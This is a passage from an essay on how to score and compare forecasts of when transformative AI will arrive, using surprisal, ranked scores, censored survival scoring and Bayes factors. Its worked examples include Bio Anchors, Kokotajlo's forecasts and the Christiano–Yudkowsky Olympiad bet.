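The logarithmic score ignores the difference because it depends only on the probability given to what happened. When there are more than two possible outcomes, it is essentially the only strictly proper rule with this property. Its defenders think this is right, because a forecaster who said "2033" with 90% confidence said that 2032 was unlikely, and 2032 is what happened. Surprisal also helps in deciding what to believe, because Bayes' theorem uses the ratio of an outcome's probabilities under two hypotheses to update the odds between them. Adding up bits over a series of forecasts is the same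 as multiplying those ratios.

The main objection to the logarithmic score is that one bad miss can outweigh all of a forecaster's other results, and a forecaster who gave 0% to what happened gets an infinite penalty. Avati, Duan and colleagues (2018) met this problem in *Countdown Regression*, when training neural networks to predict when hospital patients would die. Training on the logarithmic score encourages a model to hedge, and they found that it could produce distributions too wide to be useful to a doctor. They adapted the CRPS to handle patients who were still alive and trained on that instead, using health records that included one set of more than 3 million patients. The predictions became sharper and stayed calibrated. This is good evidence about how to train a model on many cases, but weaker evidence about how to judge one forecast of one event, because there the score isn't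 used to train anything.

A better argument for the ranked score here is that a wrong date can be close to the right one or far from it. The year 2033 is close to 2032, whereas the losing candidates in an election have no comparable distance from the winner. A government preparing for transformative AI would lose little by planning for a date one year too late, but might lose a great deal by planning for 2090.

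But because the ranked score gives credit for near misses, a forecast that ruled out the actual date can score better than one that allowed for it. Suppose a forecaster spread all the probability evenly over the years 2036–2045, and the event comes at the end of 2032. That forecaster's ranked score is 6.3 years, far better than the 17.0 for Bio Anchors, but Bio Anchors has the better surprisal, 3.3 bits against infinity. The narrow forecast would have been more useful to a planner, though anyone who took it literally would have wrongly ruled out 2032. Surprisal is the better guide to whether an arrival should reduce confidence in a forecast, and the ranked score is the better guide to how much the forecast harmed people who relied on it.

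### Improbable and surprising

A bridge player is dealt one of 635,013,559,600 equally likely hands. Any hand therefore has a surprisal of about 39 bits, but players usually aren't surprised by the cards they get.

In 1948 the mathematician Warren Weaver proposed an index to deal with cases like this. He compared the probability of what happened with the probability that one should expect an outcome to have:

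surprise index = (sum of *p*ᵢ² over all possible outcomes) ÷ *p*.

The sum is the average of the outcomes' probabilities, each weighted by how often that outcome occurs. An index well above 1 means that something much less likely than usual has happened. All bridge hands are equally likely, so every hand has an index of exactly 1.

The index also works when outcomes are not equally likely. *A surprising result about surprise index* (Cook, 2024) discusses it for the Poisson distribution, which describes counts of independent events, such as calls to a busy switchboard. For a large average of λ calls a day, Weaver's sum is close to 1/(2√(πλ)). With an average of 10,000 calls a day, the chance of exactly 10,000 is only 0.4%, or 8 bits. Weaver's sum is 0.28%, so the index is 0.7 and the count is unsurprising. A day with exactly 10,300 calls has an index of about 60.

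The statistician I. J. Good later generalised the index. One version, measured in bits, is the surprisal of the actual outcome minus the average surprisal the forecaster should have expected. A score of zero means the outcome was as surprising as expected. Here are both indices for Bio Anchors, with the future divided into four periods.

| Period of arrival | Probability | Surprisal | Weaver's index | Good's index |
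|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021–2032 | 10% | 3.3 bits | 3.0 | 1.5 bits |
| 2033–2053 | 40% | 1.3 bits | 0.7 | −0.5 bits |
| 2054–2100 | 28% | 1.8 bits | 1.1 | 0.0 bits |
| Later or never | 22% | 2.2 bits | 1.3 | 0.3 bits |

Arrival by 2032 is slightly surprising on both indices. It is about a third as likely as the outcome one should have expected.

Both indexes depend on how the reviewer slices the range of dates. If the reviewer treats each year up to 2100 separately but leaves "later or never" as a single block of 22%, that block dominates Weaver's sum, so even the most likely year has an index of about 3, the same as arrival by 2032 in the table. Good's version is less sensitive, giving the most likely year less than 0.2 bits, but it would also change if the reviewer split up the last block.

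A bridge hand of thirteen spades is a harder case. Weaver's index is still 1, but the players would be astonished. The hand is exactly as improbable as any other specific hand, but the players can imagine that somebody arranged the deck, which would make thirteen spades far more probable.

The philosopher Paul Horwich based an account of surprise on this idea in 1982. In his account, an outcome is surprising when it was improbable given our beliefs, some rival hypothesis made it much more probable, and that rival was not too far-fetched to begin with. *Seeing Patterns in Randomness* (Maguire, Moser and colleagues, 2018) also rejects the view that surprise is just low probability, and connects surprise with patterns people notice where they expected noise.

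This explains why 3.3 bits can be more of a surprise than 5.6. The model's probability that transformative AI would arrive in 2041 was only about 2%, but no serious view of AI singled out that year. If AI did arrive then, someone could invent the hypothesis "exactly 2041", under which the outcome was certain and so fifty times likelier than under the model. But a person who gave that hypothesis a 1 in 10,000 chance beforehand would give it only about 1 in 200 afterwards, and could still ignore it. Arrival by 2032 is different because people already held a rival view under which it was likely, that AI would improve much faster than Cotra assumed. If the probability of arrival by 2032 was 50% on that view, compared with 10% on the model, the event would be five times likelier on the rival view.

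On Horwich's account, how surprising an outcome is depends partly on which alternatives people had thought of. This suits the reviewer's purpose, which is to decide whether to keep trusting the ideas behind the forecast, although some people may dislike it.

### Does an early death refute a life table?

One defence of Bio Anchors compares it with life insurance. In 1990, a 52-year-old American woman had a median of about 30 years left to live, which put her median year of death around 2020. By the defence's figures, 5% of such women had died by 2005. If one of them did die by then, nobody would say that her insurer had predicted she would die in 2020, or that her death refuted the life table.

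The comparison is right about medians. An insurer who gives 2020 as the median isn't promising that the woman will live until then. If the table gives her early death a 5% probability, that death carries 4.3 bits of surprise, slightly more than arrival by 2032 would under Bio Anchors. The argument would work just as well if the true share of early deaths were 10%.

The analogy fails because of the evidence behind the table. If the table rests on the records of 100,000 such women, 5,000 of whom died within 15 years, one more early death makes the count 5,001 out of 100,001, which is still 5.00%. A rival table that gave early death a 25% chance would have made this woman's death five times as likely, but it would also have predicted 25,000 early deaths among the first 100,000 women, so people would already have rejected it. The insurer therefore learns something about the woman from her early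 death, but practically nothing about whether the table is right.

Bio Anchors has no such records to draw on, because transformative AI has never arrived before. Its 10% comes from Cotra's judgments about how much computation transformative AI needs and how quickly computation gets cheaper. Suppose again that the faster view gave arrival by 2032 a 50% chance, and that a reviewer finds the two views equally credible. If transformative AI arrives by then, the reviewer's confidence in Bio Anchors should fall from one half to one sixth. The insurer had no reason to change its mind over the same fivefold ratio, but the reviewer does, because the reviewer had no earlier evidence that settled which view was right.

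Insurers can also check their tables against more cases. If 20 out of 100 women died by 2005 when the table gave each a 5% chance of dying by then, the probability of a result that bad would be less than one in a million if the table were right, and the insurer would start looking for a mistake. Transformative AI can arrive for the first time only once, so we can't check a forecast of its arrival date this way.

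News that arrives before the event also works differently. An insurer who learns in 1995 that the woman is seriously ill will expect her to die sooner but won't change the table. By contrast, when Cotra moved her median to 2040 in 2022, she was revising the equivalent of the table. According to Epoch AI, she had lowered her threshold for what would count as transformative AI and had come to think it more likely that scaling up existing methods would be enough.

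The analogy is therefore a good reply to the claim that an arrival in 2032 would prove Bio Anchors wrong, but not to the weaker claim that it would be evidence against Bio Anchors.

### When the event comes late

The same measures apply to late arrivals, and they show that the Bio Anchors forecast is lopsided. A late arrival would be as surprising as one in 2032 only if it fell beyond the 90th percentile, which lies after 2100, if it exists at all. Arrival in the 2090s, some 40 years after the median, would still be below the 78th percentile. Arrival after 2100, or no arrival at all, would carry 2.2 bits of surprise, a full bit less than arrival by 2032.

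The ranked score reverses that order. It is 21.8 years for an arrival at the end of 2100 and 17.0 for one at the end of 2032, because it adds a penalty for every year in which the event had probably happened according to the model but actually hadn't. If AI arrived at the end of 2100, a reader who followed the model would have spent nearly half a century expecting it. Which miss is worse depends on whether the reviewer cares about probability or time.

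Moving a forecast earlier makes early arrival less surprising and late arrival more surprising. Epoch AI's version of Cotra's 2022 forecast gives a 15% chance of arrival by 2030, so arrival by then would score 2.7 bits of surprise instead of 3.6. It also gives a 97% chance of arrival by 2100, partly because of the curve Epoch AI fitted, so arrival after that would score 5.1 bits instead of 2.2.

A forecast that AI will arrive soon can miss by many years without much surprise if its distribution has a long tail. In Ord's essay for Forethought, the middle 80% of Kokotajlo's forecast runs from 2027 to some time after 2050, so arrival three years before the 2030 median would be about as surprising as arrival more than twenty years after it. Ord also divides the forecast by US presidential terms, which leaves a 24% chance of arrival after January 2037. Although many people would have been mocking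 the forecast for years by then, such a late arrival would carry only 2.1 bits of surprise.

A forecaster who rules out late dates is less protected against a large surprise. Ord quotes Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, who said in early 2025 that AI resembling a new country of highly intelligent people would come "possibly by 2026 or 2027 (and almost certainly no later than 2030)". If "almost certainly" means 95%, an arrival in 2031 or later would carry at least 4.3 bits of surprise. Missing that limit by only a year would then be more surprising under Amodei's forecast than an arrival two decades before the median would be under Bio Anchors.

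## Scoring a forecast while the event has not yet happened

A reviewer who opens an old AI forecast will often find that the event has not happened. The reviewer has no arrival date to compare with the forecast, but knows that the event, if it ever comes, will come after today. Statisticians call this partial knowledge right-censoring. It is routine in survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies how long things take to happen. For example, when a medical trial ends, some patients are still alive, and the doctors know only that these patients have lived at least that long. *Proper Scoring Rules for Survival Analysis* (Yanagisawa, 2023) mentions credit scoring and fraud detection as other applications of survival analysis.

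To score an open forecast we need the survival function, *S*(*t*), the probability that the event has not happened by time *t*. It equals 1 − *F*(*t*), where *F*(*t*) is the cumulative curve. For the invented forecast of 2015, *S*(*t*) was 90% at the end of 2025 and 60% at the end of 2035. *S*(*t*) never rises, and it never reaches zero if the forecaster thinks the event may never happen.

### The censored logarithmic score

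Suppose a reviewer decides in advance to check a forecast on a date *c*. Either the event will have happened at some earlier time *t*, or it will not have happened. For an event at *t*, the forecast supplies a density *f*(*t*), which is the probability per year around that time (the steepness of the cumulative curve). For no event, it supplies *S*(*c*). The densities up to *c* add up to *F*(*c*), and *F*(*c*) + *S*(*c*) = 1, so these numbers make up a complete forecast of what the reviewer will find. Applying the ordinary logarithmic score to that forecast gives the censored logarithmic score:

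penalty = −log₂ *f*(*t*) if the event happened at time *t*, before *c*;

penalty = −log₂ *S*(*c*) if it has not happened by *c*.

Jonkers, Van Wallendael and colleagues (2026) derive the score in essentially this way in *Proper Scoring Rules for Right-Censored Survival Data*. It is proper because it is the ordinary logarithmic score, which is proper, applied to a slightly different question. The forecaster's probabilities for dates after *c* affect the score only through their total, *S*(*c*). Two forecasters who agree about every date up to 2030 get the same score in 2030, even if one expects the event in 2031 and the other expects it never to happen.

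Published forecasts rarely state densities, so a reviewer will usually use the probability of the year or decade in which the event arrived. The penalty then builds up over time. If the event had not come by the end of 2025, the forecaster of 2015 would have had a penalty of −log₂ 0.9, or 0.15 bits. The forecaster gave arrival in the next decade a probability of 30%, which corresponds to a total penalty of 1.74 bits. That total is the 0.15 bits already incurred plus 1.58 bits for an arrival that had, by then, a one in three chance of coming in that decade. A reviewer can therefore update the penalty every year without counting anything twice, and the final penalty cannot be lower than the penalty so far.

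### A forecast of 27% against one of 5%

Kokotajlo's distribution in Ord's essay for Forethought gives a 27% chance of expert-level AI by 2028. We take "by 2028" to mean by the end of 2028, and compare his forecast with an imaginary forecaster's 5%.

| What has happened by the end of 2028 | Kokotajlo's penalty | Rival's penalty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No arrival | 0.45 bits | 0.07 bits | 0.38 bits in the rival's favour |
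| Arrival | 1.89 bits | 4.32 bits | 2.43 bits in Kokotajlo's favour |

The event was 5.4 times as likely to happen under Kokotajlo's forecast as under the rival's, but its not happening was only 1.3 times as likely under the rival's as under Kokotajlo's. It would therefore take more than six independent non-events of this kind to cancel out the evidence from one event that happened.

A reviewer who began by thinking the two forecasts equally credible would raise Kokotajlo's from 50% to 84% after an arrival, but would lower it only to 43% after no arrival. No arrival is weak evidence here because both forecasters expected it. The difference is fair to the rival because the reviewer started with only a 16% chance of arrival, so the larger but less likely increase balances the smaller but more likely decrease.

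The event's failure to happen is stronger evidence when the forecasts differ more. Kokotajlo's distribution gives only a 24% chance that the event won't have happened by January 2037. If the rival's gives 80%, reaching that date without the event would favour the rival by more than three to one. Forecasts that gave the event a higher chance of happening by a given date also lose more if it doesn't. If AI that can do all white-collar work doesn't arrive before 2028, the forecasts of 35–65% that Lifland and colleagues, including Kokotajlo, made in November 2026 will lose between 0.6 and 1.5 bits. Bio Anchors gave transformative AI at most about a 5% chance of arriving by the end of 2026, so it has lost less than 0.1 bits in six years.

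A reviewer should score Kokotajlo's older and newer forecasts separately, each with its original date.

### Early arrivals and the questions still open

Suppose a forecaster gives each of 100 unrelated events a constant chance of about 2.3% a year, which puts every median 30 years away, and suppose these probabilities are exactly right. After five years the survival function is 2^(−5/30), or 89%, so about 11 of the events will have happened, each at least 25 years before its median. That is the number the forecaster expected, but a critic who looks only at those 11 events will conclude that the forecaster predicted dates that were far too late.

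Leaving out the open questions can also give the worse forecaster the better score. For example, a rival might assign every event a median of 10 years, which is much too early. The table compares the two forecasters by the censored logarithmic score after five years.

| Questions | Number | Better forecast on an average question | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event has happened | 11 | Rival's, by 1.4 bits | Rival ahead by 16 bits |
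| Event has not happened | 89 | Correct one, by 0.33 bits | Correct forecaster ahead by 30 bits |
| All | 100 | – | Correct forecaster ahead by 14 bits |

Each silence is weak evidence, but there are enough of them to outweigh the arrivals.

*Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring* (Taggart, Loveday and Louis, 2026) shows the same problem in a simulation of 10,000 products from an assembly line. Each product's lifetime is the sum of three random parts, which average three months, two months and one month. Two forecasters, Hannah and Penny, know the first two parts for each product. Hannah also has the right distribution for the third, while Penny thinks it averages half a month, so Hannah is the better forecaster by design. Once every product has failed, Hannah's average ranked score (the CRPS, where lower is better) is 0.50 months and Penny's is 0.58. But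 if a reviewer looks after four months and scores only the 21% of products that have failed by then, Penny gets 0.24 and Hannah 0.32. When only past events are scored, a forecaster gets the best score by forecasting that every event is certain to happen before the review.

Despite this trap, too many early arrivals are still evidence that a forecaster was too slow. If 40 of the 100 events had happened within five years, the forecaster would have been too slow, since chance alone would rarely produce more than about 18. That calculation depends on the events being unrelated. A single advance can bring several AI milestones forward together, so a high count of early arrivals is weaker evidence that an AI forecast was too slow.

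AI solved a Millennium problem about 28 years before the median forecast of the surveyed researchers. To judge whether their forecasts were generally too late, we need to look at all the milestones they forecast, including those not yet reached.

### Cutting the forecast off at the review date

Taggart and colleagues prove that a reviewer can adapt any strictly proper score to work before all the events have happened. The reviewer moves all the probability that a forecast puts after the review date onto that date, treats any event that has not yet happened as happening on that date, and then applies the score as usual. They call the resulting score strictly locally proper, which means that a forecaster minimises the expected penalty only by stating the right probabilities for all dates before the review, and that probabilities for later dates make no difference.

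To prove the theorem, we also move the part of the true distribution that falls after the review date onto that date. This gives the true distribution of what the reviewer will see. A strictly proper score gives its lowest expected penalty only to a forecast that matches this distribution. The theorem is a special case of a result by de Punder and colleagues. For the logarithmic score, it gives the censored formula above. For the ranked score, the sum stops at the review date, as the sum for Bio Anchors stopped at 2100. With a six-month cut-off, both scores again put Hannah ahead of Penny.

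Some scores designed for censored data fail this test. Avati, Duan and colleagues trained their hospital model on an adapted ranked score, and with a two-month cut-off that score rates Penny better by 0.005 to 0.007. If the event has happened, the score penalizes any doubt the forecast still left on dates after the cut-off, but if it hasn't, the score ignores those dates. Probability placed after the cut-off can therefore only hurt. Forecasters do best by claiming the event is certain to have happened by the cut-off, which is a reason not to rank them with this score.

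Even a proper score can reverse its ranking of two flawed forecasters as time passes. Omar knows as much as Hannah, but expects the third part of each lifetime to average three months when it really averages one. Muli knows only the first part, but makes no mistakes about the rest. With a six-month cut-off, Omar's ranked score is better, at 0.38 against Muli's 0.44. With a twelve-month cut-off, Muli's is slightly better, at 0.92 against 0.94, because Omar's extra knowledge helps most with early failures and his overestimate hurts him most later. AI forecasters who lead in 2030 could likewise fall behind by 2040 without either ranking being wrong.

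Taggart and colleagues also prove that no score of this kind can work for a forecast that consists only of a mean date. Suppose two forecasters each spread 90% of their probability evenly over the next 20 years. One puts the remaining 10% on year 25 and the other puts it on year 95. Their means are 11.5 and 18.5 years, but nothing that happens in the first 20 years can show which of them is right. A reviewer can score their medians, which are both about 11 years. AI forecasters have another reason to avoid the mean, which is infinite if there is any chance that the event never happens.

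The method also works on real forecasts when most of the events do not happen within the forecast period. Taggart and colleagues compared two systems that forecast when rivers in Australia's Nepean–Hawkesbury catchment will first reach flood level. More than 81% of the time, the river did not reach even the minor flood level in the seven days the forecast covered. One system still scored better, with an average penalty of 3.3 hours against 3.7, and the difference was statistically significant. But this comparison used forecasts issued at 665 times for eight places, and AI forecasting has far fewer cases.

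### When the cut-off varies

A reviewer of one AI forecast can choose a single cut-off date, but medical researchers often can't, because patients leave a study at different times. When a patient dies during the study, nobody knows when that patient would otherwise have left. Jonkers and colleagues deal with this by working out what the forecast implies the researchers would see for each possible cut-off, and scoring that. They then average the scores over the cut-offs that fit the data, weighted by how likely each one is.

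The averaged score is provably proper if the weights are right and the cut-off is independent of the event's timing, given what is known about the patient. It can test a forecast only up to the latest possible cut-off. Averaging doesn't change the logarithmic score, because a death at time *t* has a penalty of −log *f*(*t*) whatever the cut-off would have been, and a survivor's cut-off is known.

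The weights have to come from the study, not from the forecast being scored. In Yanagisawa's earlier scores, a case in which the event has not happened yet counts partly towards later dates on which it might happen. Yanagisawa proves that these scores are proper under certain conditions, including correct weights, but the correct weights depend on the true distribution of event dates, which the forecasters are trying to predict. People can avoid needing that distribution by taking the weights from each forecast as they score it.

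Jonkers and colleagues tested that shortcut on simulated data with five forecasts, one of them true. Their own scores ranked the true forecast first under all four kinds of censoring. When the weights were taken from each forecast, the logarithmic version ranked the true forecast second under three of the four.

The fourth kind of censoring was a deliberate stress test. Half of the events happened around the middle of the period and half at the very end, and in 60% of cases observation stopped just before the middle. The four rival forecasts gave the event a 0.1% to 5% chance of happening around the middle, when the true chance was 50%. Yet the shortcut versions of the Brier and ranked scores put the true forecast last. When observation stopped early, these scores used the forecast being tested to fill in when the event would have happened. For a rival forecast, that meant the end of the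 period, so it got credit for a prediction that only the forecast itself supported. Defending a failed forecast of AI by 2030 because the same forecaster now says AI is only a year away would be a similar mistake.

Reviews of AI forecasts can easily violate the assumption that the cut-off is independent of the event. People tend to look back at old forecasts just after something dramatic has happened, and a reviewer who starts because a milestone was reached will always find that it was reached before the cut-off. Choosing the review date in advance avoids this.

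Proper scores also need many cases to produce meaningful rankings, because the better forecaster may lose on a single forecast of a single event. In *When Are Scoring Rules Proper?*, Zobolas, Sonabend and colleagues (2022) recommend testing survival models on at least 50 to 100 cases. They also find that a popular Brier score for censored data can favour forecasts that put events too early if the study ends before everyone has had the event. Jonkers and colleagues derive the same score and find it proper for dates the study can reach, given the right weights, so the two papers don't entirely agree about it. The censored logarithmic score is the safer choice because it favoured the true distribution in both sets of simulations.

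### Restating a forecast after silent years

Once some years have passed without the event, even someone who fully believes the original forecast should no longer quote its original probabilities. To bring them up to date, remove the periods that have passed and divide what is left by the survival function:

probability of arrival by *t*, given none by *c* = [*F*(*t*) − *F*(*c*)] ÷ *S*(*c*).

Here is Kokotajlo's distribution again, split by US presidential term.

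| Period of arrival | Original forecast | If nothing has come by January 2029 | If nothing has come by January 2033 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before January 2029 | 28% | – | – |
| January 2029 – January 2033 | 35% | 49% | – |
| January 2033 – January 2037 | 13% | 18% | 35% |
| Later or never | 24% | 33% | 65% |

The original median was 2030, about four years away when Ord wrote. If the event has not happened by January 2029, the median moves to early 2033, again about four years away. If it has not happened by January 2033, the median moves beyond January 2037, more than four years away. A forecaster using this distribution therefore has to keep saying "about four years", even though that may look evasive.

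The invented 2015 forecast behaves differently. Its median was the end of 2040, 25 years away. After ten years without the event, the restated median is the middle of 2043, only 17 or 18 years away. Time passing without the event can never by itself move the median date earlier, but the remaining wait can get shorter or longer.

How the remaining wait changes as time passes depends on the hazard, the chance that the event happens in the next year given that it hasn't happened yet. If the hazard is constant, the wait doesn't change. The forecaster with 100 events and 30-year medians should still say "30 years" about every event that remains open, however long it has been open. The wait gets shorter if the hazard keeps rising and longer if it keeps falling.

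A rising hazard makes sense when the event depends on something that builds up, as transformative AI does in Bio Anchors, where computation becomes more affordable each year. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) describes how AI could speed up AI research, which would raise the hazard. It also describes how growth in computation and in the number of researchers could slow as companies run into limits on chips, energy, investment and recruitment, which would lower the hazard.

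In the same post, Lifland forecast when AI will be able to replace a company's entire coding staff, with a 10th percentile of mid-2027, a median of mid-2032 and a 90th percentile of 2085. These dates imply an average hazard of about 11% a year between the 10th percentile and the median, and about 3% a year between the median and the 90th percentile. If such AI has not arrived by 2033, anyone who still holds this forecast should expect a longer wait from then than Lifland did in 2025. In a reply to a reader, AI Futures Project said that if AI looks further away after another year of data, the forecasters may become less certain of the date, because the uncertainty spreads over more years.

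The hazard can also fall because the forecaster doesn't know which view of AI is right. Suppose a forecaster gives equal credence to a fast view, with a hazard of 20% a year, and a slow view, with a hazard of 1%. The combined hazard starts at 10.5%, and the median wait is about 10 years. After ten years without the event, the fast view holds only 11% of the credence. The combined hazard is down to 3% and the median wait is about 58 years, even though the hazard under each view is the same as before. A forecaster who is unsure between two views should therefore shift credence toward the slower one, whereas someone confident in a single view might just add a few years to the date.

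Some forecasts already account for the years in which the event did not happen. According to Epoch AI, Tom Davidson's semi-informative priors model gives an 8% chance of AGI by 2036, given that there is no AGI yet. A reviewer who updates that forecast should adjust only for the years since Davidson made it, because the model already accounts for the earlier ones.

An old forecast also needs to be adjusted for the years that have passed without the event before anyone compares it with a new one. Bio Anchors gave a median of 2053, but its forecast included a small chance of arrival before 2027. Removing that chance moves the median one to four years later, depending on how steeply the cumulative probability rises around 2053. The gap between Bio Anchors and today's shorter forecasts is therefore slightly wider than the gap between the published medians.

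The restated forecast accounts only for the event not having happened yet, and other evidence can easily outweigh that. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median for the full automation of coding had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in about three months. Three months without the event would by themselves have pushed the median slightly later, but AI had improved at coding faster than they expected.

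## Comparing forecasters who disagreed

When two people have forecast the same event, a reviewer can ask which of them the outcome favours, and by how much. The Bayes factor answers this. It is the probability one forecaster gave to what happened, divided by the probability the other gave:

Bayes factor = *P*(outcome, according to A) ÷ *P*(outcome, according to B).

A reviewer multiplies the prior odds that A's view is right rather than B's by the Bayes factor, which is the probability A gave to the outcome divided by the probability B gave to it. The base-2 logarithm of this factor is B's surprisal minus A's, so the reviewer can calculate the factor from the difference between their logarithmic scores.

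### The Olympiad forecasts

In November 2021, Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two researchers on the dangers of advanced AI, looked for a disagreement that events would soon settle. They found one in the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest in which school students try to solve six hard problems. Christiano's *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022) sets out the terms. Christiano gave an 8% chance that an AI built before the contest would win gold in at least one year from 2022 to 2025. Yudkowsky gave at least 16%, which Christiano treated as exactly 16%. A reader added a forecast of 30%.

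In July 2025 systems from OpenAI and Google reached gold-medal scores. A prediction market on the question resolved "yes", and Christiano agreed.

| Forecaster | Chance of gold by 2025 | Surprisal, given gold | Surprisal if there had been no gold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano | 8% | 3.6 bits | 0.12 bits |
| Yudkowsky | 16% | 2.6 bits | 0.25 bits |
| Reader | 30% | 1.7 bits | 0.51 bits |

The result favours Yudkowsky over Christiano by a factor of two, or one bit. If there had been no gold, it would have favoured Christiano by a factor of 0.92 ÷ 0.84, or 1.1, about an eighth of a bit. Christiano worked out both figures in advance.

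Yudkowsky won the comparison even though he thought a gold by 2025 was unlikely. A Bayes factor only shows which of two forecasters did better, and the reader who gave it a 30% chance did better than both.

### How much one bit should count

Before the outcome was known, Christiano also wrote down how a gold would change his views. It would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to perhaps 40%, and his probability of a "hard takeoff", an abrupt surge in AI's abilities, from 30% to 50%. It would also be some evidence that his error bars were too narrow. But he thought it would reveal little about the nature of intelligence or whether AI progress is smooth, because the bet mostly tested his intuition about a field he had never worked in.

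Yudkowsky commented on how they had chosen the question. They settled on the Olympiad only after he had named several events that seemed more likely on Christiano's view than on his own, such as the world economy doubling within four years before the world ends. This matters because a single question picked from many may happen to suit one side. In the original exchange, Yudkowsky had hoped to make a few modest bets before trying for anything decisive.

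Christiano at first suggested that anyone who had trusted the two of them equally should trust Yudkowsky twice as much after a gold medal. One reader thought 1.05 times was more accurate, since neither man had put much work into the question. Christiano agreed that doubling was unreasonable as advice. The bet compared a few hours' thought by each person, whereas observers want to know whose general view of AI is right.

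Christiano's own numbers support the objection. He started at 4% for a gold and doubled that after looking through past contests. If he had stayed at 4%, the Bayes factor would have been four instead of two. A little research changed his forecast by a factor of two, as much as the disagreement that remained.

To allow for this, suppose that someone with Christiano's general view would say 8% three times out of four and 16% otherwise, and that someone with Yudkowsky's would say 16% three times out of four and 8% otherwise. The average probability of a gold is then 10% under Christiano's view and 14% under Yudkowsky's, a factor of only 1.4. The factor of two is correct for comparing the two stated forecasts, but it overstates how strongly a gold favors Yudkowsky's general view over Christiano's.

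Some results don't help decide between Christiano and Yudkowsky. Christiano gave a 4% chance that AI would solve the hardest problem in one of the four contests, and about 20% that it would win a bronze or silver. He said in advance that a bronze or silver would earn Yudkowsky no credit unless Yudkowsky gave a probability for it. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* reports that the 2025 systems failed to solve that year's one "brutal" problem. This supports Christiano's caution but doesn't count against Yudkowsky, who had given no probability.

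The bet would also have given Yudkowsky the same single bit for a gold in 2022 as for one in 2025, although the earlier gold would have been far more surprising. One participant in the discussion under *I bet $500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026* said they would have expected transformative AI well before 2030 if the gold had come in 2023. By July 2025, a gold was not much of a surprise. Epoch AI points out that Google had already announced a system in May that solved a medium-hard problem from the American olympiad. Anyone who had followed such results had already updated their beliefs by July, and should not have counted the same evidence again. The 2021 forecasts still get their full scores, because the forecasters had none of this evidence.

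### Cotra's 2050 against "well before 2050"

Yudkowsky's dispute with Cotra over Bio Anchors is harder to score because only Cotra published probabilities. Yudkowsky's *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021) is a dialogue in which he argues with imaginary versions of earlier forecasters and of Open Philanthropy, Cotra's employer. He mainly objects that machines will use computation so differently from brains and evolution that we can't use biology to estimate how much they need. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would expect human-level AI to arrive when computers can draw 20 watts. He also notes an old joke that strong AI is always thirty years away, which is where Cotra's 2020 report put it.

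The imaginary Open Philanthropy asks how Yudkowsky can know that the estimate is too late if it is uninformative. Yudkowsky concedes that the question is partly fair. He replies that the biological method tells us very little about when AI will arrive and that, separately, his own view of AI implies that Cotra's dates are too late. He declines to give a median, calling the naming of years "a cognitively harmful sort of activity", but admits that his behaviour reveals one that "seems to fall well before 2050".

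The date when AI arrives can't show whether a forecaster's method was valid, because a bad method can give the right date by luck. Yudkowsky makes this point about the roboticist Hans Moravec, whose forecast of strong AI by about 2010 he considers baseless whether or not it came true. A Bayes factor can only compare the forecasters' claims about dates, and calculating one requires someone to supply the probabilities they left out.

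Many people read "well before 2050" as a median of about 2040, which means a 50% chance of transformative AI by then. Bio Anchors gave about 25%. If transformative AI arrives by 2040, the factor is 50% ÷ 25%, or two, against Cotra, the same as for the Olympiad. If it doesn't, the factor is 75% ÷ 50%, or 1.5, in her favour. Cotra's defenders conclude that the two forecasts were never far apart, and that it makes no sense to call a median of 2050 absurd and one of 2040 wise.

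That is a good reply if AI arrives in the late 2030s, but an earlier arrival would separate the two forecasts more. The table gives three readings of Yudkowsky's position, each assuming a constant yearly chance of arrival from the end of 2021. That assumption is a guess, because he never described the shape of his distribution.

| Median read into Yudkowsky's remarks | His implied chance by the end of 2032 | Factor for Yudkowsky if AI arrives by then | Factor for Cotra if AI has not arrived by the end of 2040 |
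|---|---|---|---|
| 2045 | 27% | 2.7 | 1.3 |
| 2040 | 33% | 3.3 | 1.5 |
| 2030 | 57% | 5.7 | 3.2 |

The 2030 reading comes from Yudkowsky's later remarks. In December 2022, just after the release of ChatGPT, he guessed on Twitter that AGI would take surprisingly long, and that a child conceived that day might have a fair chance of living to see kindergarten. That child would start kindergarten in September 2028, so if "a fair chance" means even odds, his median for the end of humanity was 2028. Some of Cotra's defenders argue that if AI able to destroy humanity comes only after 2037, these implied forecasts will have done worse than her explicit one. The last row of the table supports their argument, provided they have read Yudkowsky correctly.

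But a remark from December 2022 is poor evidence of what Yudkowsky believed a year earlier, before ChatGPT. By December 2022, Cotra had moved her median to 2040, the same year that people read into Yudkowsky's essay. A fair comparison uses forecasts made at about the same time, so the remark should be compared with her 2022 forecast, not her 2020 report. The two also forecast different events, a tenfold acceleration of economic growth for Cotra and AGI or the end of the world for Yudkowsky. Neither event has happened, so none of the factors in the table applies yet.

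### Reading a forecast from bets and conduct

People who want a numerical forecast from Yudkowsky often use a bet he made in 2017 with the economist Bryan Caplan. Caplan paid him $100, and Yudkowsky will pay back $200 if the world has not ended by 2030. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* (2022) describes this as 50-50 odds, though "not totally seriously". Cotra once misread the terms as two to one and concluded that Yudkowsky put the chance of doom by 2030 above two thirds.

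Even the correct odds don't establish that Yudkowsky's credence was 50%. Accepting a bet shows only that the bettor liked its terms, and here the terms include a loan of about 13 years. At 4% annual interest, a bettor would value $100 in 2017 as much as $167 in 2030, and so would break even if they expected to repay $167 on average. That happens when the chance of doom is about 17%, so such a bettor could accept with any credence from about 17% up. Yudkowsky has also said that the bet began as a joke and didn't necessarily express a considered view, though he allowed that people might draw some conclusion from the year that came to mind.

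People's actions are even harder to interpret, because people plan for the futures in which planning helps. In 2016 Yudkowsky said he seemed to be acting on a horizon of 8 to 40 years, partly because he could do very little in less than 8. An observer would therefore have been wrong to treat 8 years as the early edge of his probability distribution. A reviewer can use bets and plans to rule out some credences, but can rarely infer a forecaster's median from them.

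### Scoring "I don't know" and "too late"

On a yes-or-no question, a reviewer could treat "I don't know" as 50%, which scores one bit whatever happens. There is no equivalent neutral answer for a date, because any distribution a reviewer picks to represent ignorance will imply some strong claim about timing. In the essay, Yudkowsky imagines someone so uncertain about AGI that their median is 50,000 years away, which implies about 99% confidence that AGI won't come in the next thousand years.

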